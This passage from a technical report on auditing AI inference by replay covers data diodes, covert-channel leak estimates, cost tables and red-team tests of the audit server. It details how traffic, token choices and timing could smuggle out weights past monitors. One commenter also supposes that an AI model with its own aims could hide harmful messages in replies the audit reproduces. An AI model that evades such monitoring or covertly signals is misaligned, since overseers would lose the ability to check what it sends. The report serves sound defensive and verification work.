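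Cankaya therefore relies on shared parts simple enough for both sides to inspect. The most important is the passive splitter, which copies a light signal without electronics. In the simplest type, the manufacturer fuses the glass cores of two fibres, so light that enters one leaves through both. An inspector can check it with a microscope. Splitters give the owner a copy of everything the auditor's devices send.

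The auditor's challenges come in through a one-way link, a stricter form of data diode. The sending end has a laser and no sensor, while the receiving end has a sensor and no laser. The owner also monitors the link through splitters to detect any light travelling the wrong way.

The owner checks whether the data is correct by comparing the copied output with its own calculation. But the auditor's transmitter could still hide extra bits in the timing or wavelength of the light. To remove them, the owner adds a gateway that converts the light to an electrical signal and resends the data with its own laser, in batches or at random times. The gateway could alter a verdict, so another splitter returns a copy of the resent signal to the auditor's device, which compares it with the original.

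### Blind replay

Replaying a large model takes fast AI chips. These are too complex for either side to verify, and the other side may have made them. Cankaya pairs them with a small, simple computer that one party trusts. The small computer gives the chips the inputs but not the owner's claimed result, then compares their output with that result itself. If the chips received the claimed result, malicious code in them could return it without running the model.

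In the quick replay from the first section, the model reads the finished reply in a single pass, so the replay is not blind in this sense, and a dishonest chip could return scores that favour every logged token. Cankaya's example avoids this by comparing activations, the model's internal values, which the small computer can withhold even if the chips receive the tokens. The owner would have to log a fingerprint of the activations, similar to those Karvonen and colleagues tested.

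### The leak through deliberate faults

The auditor's cluster handles the owner's weights and users' conversations, and it can leak information about them by deliberately disagreeing with the other clusters. The disagreement stops the verdict from being sent, and the auditor outside learns something from its absence. Cankaya counts each such fault as a leak of one bit and proposes a fault budget, an agreed rate of faults above which the owner may suspect an attack.

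The budget should also account for the information the cluster can convey by choosing which audit to spoil. If there are 10,000 audits a day and one fault is allowed, the cluster can spoil any one audit or none, which conveys about 13 bits. Allowing ten faults a day raises this to about 111 bits. At that rate, a 256-bit key would leak within three days, but a 1 TB model compressed 16-fold would take about 12 million years. The owner could reduce the leak to one bit a day by releasing each day's verdicts together and withholding them all if any audit failed, but a single fault would then delay all of that day's results.

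The owner and the auditor can tolerate very different amounts of leakage. Cankaya thinks hidden signals from the owner's servers can realistically be kept below a few kilobits a second, which is too slow for most secret AI work to be useful. A leak of even a few bits from the audit environment could matter. But that environment may be as small as three server racks, so it is much easier to guard strictly than a whole data centre.

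### A more detailed tap

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies the tap in more detail and calls it the Secure Gateway Device. The team has simulated the device in Python but has not built it. The simulation ran at about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. Other researchers have built equipment that cleans traffic at that speed, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small group of engineers for a few months.

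The device can sit just inside the point where encryption from the outside world ends, so it receives readable traffic. The sender can fill some packet header fields fairly freely, and one of them, the port number, can carry about 15 hidden bits per connection. The device overwrites these fields with random numbers. If one side supplied the numbers, it could hide a message in them, so the two sides use a digital coin flip, in which each commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the device combines them. The device also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.

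An auditor can sometimes recover a packet's contents from its hash. If every packet held one token in a standard template, there would be only about 200,000 possible packets, and the auditor could hash them all in advance and look up each token. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a single specialised chip could recover meaningful sequences of fewer than seven tokens within a month. Hashing 100 packets together prevents this.

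Some ways to smuggle data past the device remain. The table gives the team's worst-case estimates. The first two rows are for a single 100-gigabit link, and the rest are for a cluster of 200,000 GPUs.

| Where the owner hides the data | Estimated leak | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of packets sent in each 10 milliseconds | About 1,900 bits a second | A fixed number per connection |
| Order of packets from different connections | Potentially very high | A fixed order |
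| Choice of tokens in replies | About 40 megabits a second | More exact replay |
| Moment at which a faked breakdown cuts off a reply | About 1,000 bits a day | Checks for unusual failure rates |

The tokens matter most. An owner who controls every reply could use them to send out a secretly trained 1 TB model in under three days, or in about three and a half hours if the model were compressed 16-fold. This estimate uses a figure of about 0.1 bits per token from Rinberg and colleagues. A perfect tap is therefore of limited use until replay is close to exact.

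The specification covers only the links between the data centre and the outside world. It stops the results of secret computation from leaving, but it doesn't stop the computation itself or limit what comes in. Cankaya and colleagues also leave out the replay, the decision about which work is legal, and undeclared data centres. They assume someone else prevents signals by radio or through the power lines.

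### Other designs

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, RAND working paper) describes a simpler arrangement called a trusted cluster. The auditor supplies, secures and operates the computers, while the owner supervises their use and restricts what they can send out. This needs less equipment than three clusters whose outputs are checked against each other, but the owner has to let the auditor's machines process its secrets without a second machine to check each answer.

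Both designs must replay work from chips the auditor doesn't trust, and using the same type of chip for the audit would bring back the shared weakness described earlier. Baker and colleagues suggest the owner could convert its code to run on the auditor's hardware. The auditor could also emulate the owner's chips in software, as Cankaya did with NVIDIA's, although one expert Baker's team interviewed estimated the overhead at around 10,000 times.

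They also consider taps deeper inside the data centre, between servers or even between individual chips. These could reveal secret computation directly, but each would collect enough data to fill a 1 TB drive in roughly 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it would have to sample the traffic or process it immediately. Taps are one of six layers in their plan, along with security features in the chips, sensors that measure power use and similar signals, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect states to be able to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

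*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report published the same month, also combines special-purpose hardware in data centres with a separate data centre for the checks, which both sides would verify and which could run computations without exposing private data. According to the report, this is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Cankaya wants a system that states could install within weeks or months, so he uses parts already on sale instead of new chips.

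Parts of these systems exist. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) reports that Ulyssean and Amodo have prototyped physical taps. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a less intrusive check that measures only how much data passes between servers. On a two-server cluster, training used about 1 gigabyte a second and ordinary inference about 10 kilobytes a second, so a limit of 1 megabyte a second could block training while allowing inference. With this check, the auditor would not need to handle plaintext, but it also couldn't tell which model produced a reply or what the reply contained.

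Cankaya's back-up plan would replace the audit environment with zero-knowledge proofs, which let the owner prove cryptographically that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the private data to the auditor. One existing system needed 803 seconds on a GPU to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, an owner with 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, enough for a useful sample. But these proofs use whole numbers, and nobody has yet shown an efficient way to make them reproduce a large model's exact rounding.

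### Whether the owner can explain all its traffic

The audit assumes that the owner can account for almost everything that leaves. Cankaya asks how realistic this is, since much of the traffic has nothing to do with prompts and replies, and the way an operating system splits data into packets varies between runs. The owner can store the whole stream or use special networking software that always splits the data in the same way. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that storing a year of output from 100,000 GPUs would need about €22.5 million of disks even with very wasteful formatting, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. But a stored message can still contain hidden data if nobody can recalculate it. Reports of a GPU's temperature are one example, and the team proposes that the agreement limit them.

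A commenter on the draft argued that exact replay is far more demanding than Cankaya implies, because every library, custom program and data pipeline has to behave identically and any update can break the match. The commenter said this burden would fall on honest and forbidden work alike, so owners would move serious work to computers outside the agreement. Cankaya answered that popular inference programs already give identical results under fixed conditions and that DeepSeek's V4 inference code is fully deterministic. The commenter accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step depends on the state left by the previous step. Cankaya would start with inference and audit finished models until methods for checking training are ready.

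His experiments, described earlier, support his claim about inference, except for some compressed models. They don't show that an owner could reproduce everything else on the link, which is probably harder.

### Malice or malfunction

A mismatch can come from cheating or from a bug. An owner can cheat and blame a bug if the auditor accepts every excuse, but Cankaya expects false alarms to make the agreement collapse if the auditor treats every bug as a violation. He wants the two sides to test the system in advance, learn which false alarms are common and agree on an investigation that always ends in a finding of error or malice. He doesn't explain in the draft what that investigation would involve.

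Baker and colleagues list six reasons why an honest replay can differ from the original output, and think each has a fairly simple remedy. Besides seeds and rounding, they include models that route a request differently depending on what else is in the batch. Hardware errors are the hardest excuse to rule out. Studies they cite found at most one to thirty memory errors per billion device-hours. For 200,000 GPUs, that means no more than about one error a week, and hardly any would fall in a sampled reply. A defective machine can produce many more, as faulty memory did in EigenAI's early tests, but the owner can hand that machine over for inspection.

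A commenter on the draft thought the inspector agents were a bigger problem. The agents will sometimes flag innocent conversations, and an owner could cheat rarely enough to stay within their normal rate of false alarms until the auditor learned to ignore alarms. The commenter couldn't think of anything to build that would fix this.

Pooling evidence over time, as the monitor in the first section does, would also help. Suppose honest errors cause a mismatch in one audit in 10,000 and the auditor runs 10,000 audits a day. An owner who cheats on one reply in 10,000 raises the average from one mismatch a day to two. One day's count is too small to reveal the cheating, but over 30 days the auditor would expect about 60 mismatches instead of 30, and chance alone would almost never produce that many. As with that monitor, the baseline error rate has to be accurate, and an owner could inflate it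 by running faulty machines during the testing period.

Baker and colleagues propose that the auditor handle individual cases in steps. It first asks for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission like those used in arms control, and then samples the suspicious machines more heavily. If doubts remain, it can ask for more detailed output or have people inspect the owner's records. In an extreme case, it could demand that the owner switch off some clusters during the investigation. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of Cankaya's design, suggests that a neutral third party's computer in the audit environment could judge how serious a mismatch is. Each step gives the auditor more information, so an auditor who wanted the owner's secrets would have a reason to keep raising doubts. The owner should insist on limits to the later steps before signing.

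### Whether random checks deter a state

Cankaya aims to deter cheating rather than make it impossible. He relies on a result about "covert adversaries", who want to cheat without being discovered. They stay honest if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught is greater than the expected gain. If an owner cheats on 0.1 per cent of requests, 100 random checks a day have a 9.5 per cent chance of including at least one of them on any given day. Cheating for a single day would then be worthwhile unless the loss from being caught were more than about ten times the gain. After 30 days of the same cheating and checks, the chance of detection rises to 95 per cent.

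These figures apply only if cheating is recognised whenever a check finds it, and is then punished. Cankaya notes that the consequences must also come in time. A state that expected a decisive military advantage from a few weeks of secret work might accept near-certain discovery. It could also practise on a copy of the audit equipment and use only the methods that worked reliably there to attack the real equipment.

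One commenter pointed out that an AI model might be dishonest even if its owner is honest. A model pursuing its own aims could send harmful messages in replies that the audit server reproduces exactly, and the threat of future punishment might not deter it. The draft's threat model covers only human adversaries.

Another commenter pointed out that a cheater could more simply do the forbidden work in a data centre the auditor does not know about. Cankaya agreed that this was a very important problem but left it outside the draft's scope, and thought the solutions would be more political than technical. Baker and colleagues propose tracking chips from the factory onwards and using whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to look for hidden sites.

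*If you can't trust then verify* points out that the same design could serve rival AI companies or a government regulator. Deterrence should work better in those cases than between states, because a company would usually find it harder to hide a large data centre, and a regulator can fine it or send inspectors without risking an international crisis.

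## Pricing, choosing and testing a level

A company that audits its own service can choose how far to isolate the audit server by comparing what each level costs with the attacks it stops. Computing is the easiest cost to estimate and often the smallest. Staff and secure rooms can cost much more, and few published figures exist for them.

### The cost of replaying

The computing overhead, as a share of what the company already spends on inference, is

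overhead = *s* × *c* × *d*

where *s* is the share of replies the server replays, *c* is the cost of replaying a reply relative to generating it, and *d* is the slowdown from isolation. For short texts, Rinberg and colleagues put *c* at about a third to a fifth. If the company replays 1 per cent of its replies and *c* is a quarter, the overhead is 0.25 per cent with no slowdown. If isolation makes each replay 50 times slower, it is 12.5 per cent.

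Few forms of isolation slow a replay much. Virtual machines and GPUs in confidential mode reduce its speed by less than a tenth, and an air gap delays the verdict but doesn't slow the computation. The main exception is replaying without a GPU. The enclave that Schnabl and colleagues tested was about 110 times slower than a GPU.

Long prompts change the calculation more than most kinds of isolation do. Both machines have to read the prompt, so replay saves time only on the reply. If generating a token takes four times as long as reading one, a request with a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply takes 12,000 units of machine time to serve and 10,500 to replay, which makes *c* about 0.88. In long texts, generating a token takes even longer relative to reading one, which lowers *c* somewhat. A company whose customers mostly submit long documents should measure *c* on its own traffic.

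### The fixed floor

The audit server needs enough GPU memory for one copy of the model, however few replies it checks. The company therefore pays for the replay work or for the smallest machine that can hold the model, whichever is larger. With 1 per cent of replies sampled and no slowdown, an eight-GPU audit server is fully used only when the company has about 3,200 similar GPUs serving customers. A company with fewer GPUs still pays for the whole server.

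The table uses median on-demand prices for November 2026 from Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026).

| Machine | GPU memory | Price per hour | Price per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One L40S | 48 GB | $1.60 | $14,000 |
| Eight H100s | 640 GB | $31.36 | $275,000 |
| Eight H200s | 1,128 GB | $36.88 | $323,000 |
| Eight B300s | About 2,300 GB | $74.56 | $653,000 |

Renting the eight H200s that a 1 TB model needs costs from about $146,000 to $966,000 a year, depending on the provider. Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* works out at $378,000. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that H200 rents had risen 160 per cent since January, so a budget set in January would have covered less than 40 per cent of the rent by the autumn.

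Buying protects against such rises, and it is the only choice if the company wants the machine in its own locked room. IntuitionLabs cites an estimate of $320,000 to $420,000 for a server with eight H200s, which is roughly 12 to 16 months' rent. Power, cooling and repairs are extra.

Sarı found that interruptible rentals typically cost about 46 per cent less for GPUs of the H200's generation. An audit server can tolerate interruptions, but the weights would sit on a machine that the provider controls and may reassign to someone else at short notice. This makes interruptible rental a poor idea for a secret model, though it is acceptable for an openly available one.

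A different kind of check might remove the floor. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes a method in which the inference server produces a short proof of its work and the verifier needs no GPU. On a 13-billion-parameter model, the proof added about 1 per cent to the time of a ten-second inference, and checking it took 12 milliseconds. The method needs a one-time trusted set-up and changes to the production software. *TensorCommitments* also warns that partial checks can give a false sense of security.

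### What the formula leaves out

Staff are probably the largest missing cost. A separate audit server needs its own administrators, and two people have to approve each change. To cover holidays and illness, any job that always takes two people realistically needs at least three. No published figure exists for the cost of such a team.

Isolation also slows down maintenance. A security patch that takes an hour on a networked machine can take a day when two people have to test it, carry it in and measure the honest noise again. Every new model requires the same work on a larger scale. The extra work adds to the company's wage costs, and the delay adds risk because the server runs with a known flaw until the patch is installed.

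The best published prices for secure rooms are for SCIFs, which meet US government standards for handling classified intelligence. Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) puts large SCIFs at around $500 per square foot and says small or complex ones often exceed $1,000. At $1,000 per square foot, a 600-square-foot audit room would cost $600,000, but the firm adds that even modest projects can reach seven figures. FEMA's *Buildout of SCIF* (2025), a notice to builders, estimates that one facility in Virginia, including a cooling unit, would cost $6 million to $8 million and take two years.

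A private company might pay less for its audit room because it doesn't need government accreditation, and it might also save on shielding. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* finds that an air gap becomes substantially cheaper if its owner tolerates a few kilobits a second of hidden leakage. At 5 kilobits a second, a 1 TB model compressed 16-fold would take a little over three years to leak. The key that expands the seeds would leak in a twentieth of a second, so accepting this leakage makes sense only if the company replaces that key often.

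Cloud providers publish little about what isolation costs. AWS's GovCloud (US-East) region, which is for American government work, costs 17.8 per cent more on average than the cheapest AWS region and offers 39 per cent of AWS's machine types (CloudPrice, *GovCloud (US-East)*). But GovCloud is restricted but not air-gapped, and some of the price difference may be unrelated to security. For AWS's secret and top-secret clouds, only totals are public, and these can't be converted into an hourly price for an air-gapped GPU. Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026) mentions a $600 million contract with the CIA in 2013 and a plan to invest up to $50 billion in 1.3 gigawatts of AI capacity across all of AWS's government regions.

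### What high security does to an organisation

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) give the fullest recent account of these burdens in RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. They asked 20 specialists how companies could protect the research ideas behind their models, and defined five levels of protection that match the five for weights. The lowest two are ordinary good practice and impose little burden. The third adds noticeable constraints, such as network segmentation, employee monitoring and a ban on personal devices.

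The fourth level changes how people work and live. It includes air-gapped networks, two-person access, limits on foreign travel and remote work, and searches when people leave secure areas. Staff must take holidays and rotate duties, because irregularities may surface when the usual person is away. The fifth level adds vetted staff and possibly on-site living quarters, and it allows no exceptions to its rules, even when systems are down. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give no prices, but they warn that construction and vetting can take years and may need government help.

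Some of the specialists with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted the value of shielded and soundproofed rooms, while most of those from the intelligence world considered them essential against states. Both sides accepted that strong security is expensive and that the threat is real.

An audit server is easier to protect than a research department. A department's ideas are in people's heads and conversations, so protecting them restricts everyone who knows them. The audit server is one machine with a small team, and restrictions on it need not affect anyone else.

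A company that expects to need a high level should start early, because IAPS notes that building security into a data centre from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later. An operator can install a container in an afternoon, but should reserve space for a shielded room before the building is finished. Some American contractors can avoid waiting for construction because AWS offers approved companies access to existing classified facilities within weeks, but this arrangement is for defence work and wouldn't suit most audit servers.

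### The levels compared

The table assumes a 1 TB model on eight H200s, and each row includes the protections above it. The labour column is a rough estimate, since nobody has published measurements.

| Level | Attackers it adds protection against | Delay before a verdict | Machines and building | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access controls | Most outsiders with a stolen password; most ordinary employees | About a day | $13,000 to $27,000 a year for one or two borrowed hours a day | A few days a year |
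| Container | Authors of hostile records, barring a kernel or driver flaw | About a day | The same | A day a month |
| Virtual machine with its own GPUs | The same attackers, even if they have a flaw in the guest's kernel or driver | About a day | The same | Two days a month |
| Separate machine and staff | Administrators on the inference side | About an hour | $323,000 a year | Two or three people |
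| TEE | The audit server's own administrators, if they work remotely | About an hour | Little more | The same, plus a separately run key service |
| Inward diode | Intruders on the audit server who want to send out the weights | A little over an hour | $70 to more than $100,000 for the diode | Someone to collect each printed sheet |
| Full air gap | Few others; it slows attackers who send commands inside records | A week or more | A secure room for perhaps $1 million to $8 million | Two people for about a day a week, plus a day or more per model release |

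The two most expensive steps are moving to a separate machine, which stands idle for most of the day, and moving to a full air gap, which may require a building project. A TEE and a diode cost much less. The air gap adds the least protection for its price, because an inward diode already stops the weights from leaving over the network and keeps verdicts close to hourly. An air gap makes most sense for the small second server described earlier.

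### Three invented companies

The three companies below are imaginary. Each spends $300,000 a year per employee, including overheads, or about $1,300 per working day. The table values their GPUs at Sarı's median rental prices.

| | Start-up | Company with its own model | Frontier laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs serving customers | 4 L40S | 800 H200 | 50,000 B300 |
| Yearly cost of those GPUs | $56,000 | $32.3 million | $4.08 billion |
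| Level chosen | Container | Separate machine with a TEE | Inward diode, plus a small air-gapped server |
| Audit machines per year | $600 | $323,000 | $1.63 million |
| Secure room per year | None | None | $800,000 |
| Staff per year | $7,800 | $600,000 | $4.8 million |
| Total per year | $8,400 | $923,000 | $7.2 million |
| Share of inference cost | 15% | 2.9% | 0.18% |

The start-up serves Llama-3.1-8B, which anyone can download, so it has no weights to protect and mainly wants to find bugs and wrong settings. It serves 46,000 replies a day and replays 460 of them, or 1 per cent. The formula gives an overhead of 0.25 per cent, or $140 a year. In practice the start-up rents one L40S for an hour a day, which costs $584 a year, and an engineer spends half a day a month on the results. A container is enough, but an attacker who becomes root on the shared host could still falsify the verdicts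 and read the customers' conversations in the records.

The second company's model is its main asset, and it worries about criminals and its own employees. It replays 1 per cent of its replies in a TEE with a 7.5 per cent slowdown, so the formula gives about $87,000 a year. The smallest machine that can hold the model costs almost four times as much, and two administrators cost even more. A slow line sends the verdicts out every hour. An inward diode would cost little, but an engineer would have to walk to the server to read an error message. Two insiders working together, one with administrator rights on the host and one with a key to the room, could still use an interposer to defeat the TEE.

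The laboratory expects a state to make stealing its weights a priority. Its main audit server sits behind a diode that only lets data in, prints verdicts every hour and has an identical spare. Both use B300s like the production servers, which keeps the threshold tight. A third, air-gapped server runs different code on H200s and rechecks a few records a week. The building work costs $8 million, spread over ten years. Keeping two people in the room at all hours takes ten employees, since one round-the-clock post needs about five. Three more run the air-gapped server and three build the software. Replacing the printed sheets with a slow outward line would remove most of the night shifts, but it would also give an attacker a two-way channel for steering an intrusion.

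The laboratory needs to replay far less than 1 per cent of its traffic, but it may want 460 records from each of its 6,250 inference servers. At 5,000 tokens a second, the main server could replay all of these records about once a week in addition to its hourly checks, but it would be running almost around the clock.

Even with this arrangement, an attacker could still steal a small secret, such as the key to an encrypted backup, through the inference service. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues confirm that replay doesn't prevent this, so the laboratory has to keep such keys off its inference servers.

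### Planting known mismatches

Before relying on the audit server, the company should tamper with some replies and count how many the server catches. A test customer sends prompts to an inference server that the security team has deliberately misconfigured, so the records pass through the real log and record reader. The team should include faults of different sizes, such as a wrong seed, compressed weights and replies that carry hidden data. It should also damage some records before submitting them and leave others out.

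If the server catches all 300 planted mismatches of one kind, the team can be 95 per cent confident that the server misses fewer than 1 per cent of such mismatches. The team has to put the planted records straight into the sample, because in a service with 500 million messages a day and a sample of 12,460, it would otherwise have to tamper with about 1.2 million messages for 30 to be sampled. This method tests the detector but not the random selection, so the team should separately check that the server picks records evenly across machines, customers and times of day.

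An intruder could pass off real tampering as a test. To prevent this, the team lists the records it will plant, hashes the list and gives the hash to someone outside the team before the test begins. Any mismatch in a record not on the list is then real. The planted records should also look like ordinary traffic, or a compromised audit server could recognize them, report them correctly and approve everything else.

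The monitor will miss some leaks, and the company needs to know how large they can be. The team can test the monitor on streams of 250 replies with different leak rates and find the lowest rate it reliably catches. A leak of 0.03 bits per token went undetected on Qwen3-30B-A3B. At that rate, an attacker who used every reply at ChatGPT's 2024 volume could take a 1 TB model compressed 16-fold in about four months. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues expect a monitor that uses the size of each gap, rather than a yes-or-no threshold, to catch slower leaks, so the team should repeat the test whenever it changes the monitor.

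The team also has to count false alarms on honest traffic. If the target is one false flag per 10,000 tokens, a batch of 250,000 honest tokens should produce about 25. A count of 50 would mean the threshold is too strict or the two machines differ more than the company thought.

### Trying to send data out

For the next test, the company gives its own staff or hired testers root access to the audit server and asks them to get a large file out. The file should contain random data rather than the real weights, in case they succeed. They should try the obvious network connection first, then domain-name lookups, the management controller, the backup system, wireless devices and spare space in the verdict file.

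Another team measures the data that leaves the server, using equipment that the testers can't reach. The server passes if no more leaves than the design allows, such as one 12.5-kilobyte file a day. The limit can't be zero because the verdicts can always carry a little hidden data. With a diode, the team also checks that no light travels back along the fibre. With an air gap, the testers should try to carry a disk past the guards.

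The company should also test access to the audit server by having an administrator from the inference side try every account, password-reset procedure and maintenance tool available to them. If any of these gets them in, the two servers still share a means of access.

### Silence and loss

An intruder who can't falsify verdicts may stop them instead, so a machine outside the audit server should raise an alarm whenever a verdict file is late. The company can test this by unplugging the server without telling the people on duty. It should also resend the previous day's file, which the machine should reject because the batch number is old.

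A file that reports only matches can hide a failure, just as a missing file can. If the team plants ten obvious mismatches in every batch, the file should report at least ten. If it reports none, either the detector has failed or someone has tampered with the verdicts, and this should trigger the same alarm as a missing file.

The company should also practise losing the server completely. The audit team wipes a spare machine, rebuilds it from the signed image and the registered model, and times how long it takes to produce a correct verdict. Replaying a week's backlog, at 12,460 records a day, takes less than five hours at 5,000 tokens a second. Finding new hardware may take much longer. In early November, only 30 per cent of the H100 listings in Sarı's index, and 10 per cent of the B300 listings, were confirmed as available. A replacement for an isolated server also needs inspection before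 it enters the room, so a company that can't accept a long gap should keep a spare there.

The company should use the exercise to decide in advance what happens to the AI service while the audit is stopped. It can keep serving customers without checks, lower the egress limit until the audit resumes, or stop the service. Lowering the limit is a sensible compromise for a valuable model, because it slows any theft that starts while the audit is stopped.

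### Software drift or tampering

Most mismatches after a successful installation will come from drift, which happens when somebody updates a driver, setting or library on one side but not the other. The audit team can keep a few hundred reference records from a trusted machine and replay them daily alongside the live ones to find out which side changed.

| Reference records | Live records | Likely explanation |
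|---|---|---|
| Match | Match | Normal operation |
| Match | Mismatch | The inference side has changed, through an update, a fault or an intruder |
| Mismatch | Mismatch | The audit server has changed |
| Mismatch | Match | Both sides have changed in the same way, and the reference records are out of date |

When the inference side has changed, the pattern of mismatches can help distinguish an update from tampering. An update usually affects every machine that received it, starting at the time of the release. Tampering may be confined to a few machines or customers. But an intruder can wait for a release before tampering, so the timing alone can't rule tampering out.

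A better test is to run the same prompt, seed and settings on a production server that the team has just rebuilt from reviewed source code. If the rebuilt server reproduces the logged reply, the cause is probably a difference in software or hardware between the production and audit servers, and the audit team needs to make them match again. If it reproduces the audit server's reply, something was wrong on the original machine. The team may have to repeat the run under different loads, because load changes the batch size, which also affects rounding.

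The audit team should never silence an alarm by recalibrating on the traffic that triggered it, because that traffic may contain a leak.

### Responding to a confirmed mismatch

Rinberg and colleagues treat a flag as a reason to investigate, not proof of theft, and suggest a response that becomes stricter as the evidence grows. The mildest step is to limit how much text the suspected customers or machines can send. Cutting a machine's output to a tenth makes stealing through it ten times slower, and the company can easily reverse the limit if the alarm was false. A limit on customers works only with identity checks, because otherwise an attacker can open new accounts.

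If a machine keeps producing suspicious replies, the company should quarantine it and move its customers to other machines. The security team copies the machine's memory before anyone restarts it, since a restart can erase an intruder's program. The team then examines the access logs, recent code changes and settings for anything that could have altered how the software samples tokens.

As soon as the team confirms tampering, it should also replace every key the machine could reach, since the intruder may already have them even if almost none of the weights have left the machine.

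The team should then contact the customers, which Rinberg and colleagues recommend because unusual but legitimate work, such as creative writing, can trigger false alarms. But a customer may be the thief's accomplice, so the team should save the evidence first. To protect other customers' privacy, the company can count suspicious tokens under pseudonyms that change regularly, and look at an account more closely only when its count passes a set limit.

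Similar mismatches on several machines suggest that the intruder has reached something they share, such as the build system. The security team can look for the shared element by comparing the customer, GPU and software version behind each flagged reply. The team should then stop new releases and rebuild the affected servers from an older signed version.

Quarantine on that scale is expensive. At the median rent, an idle server with eight H200s wastes about $885 a day, and 1,000 of them waste about $885,000. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) warns that the cost of lost computing time complicates such decisions, and recommends response plans specific to AI incidents, including the theft of weights. Each plan should let the person on duty quarantine a single server without approval, and name the executive who can order a wider shutdown at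 any hour.

Once the servers are clean, the audit team should discard all calibration data collected since the earliest sign of the intrusion and measure the honest noise again before it trusts new verdicts.
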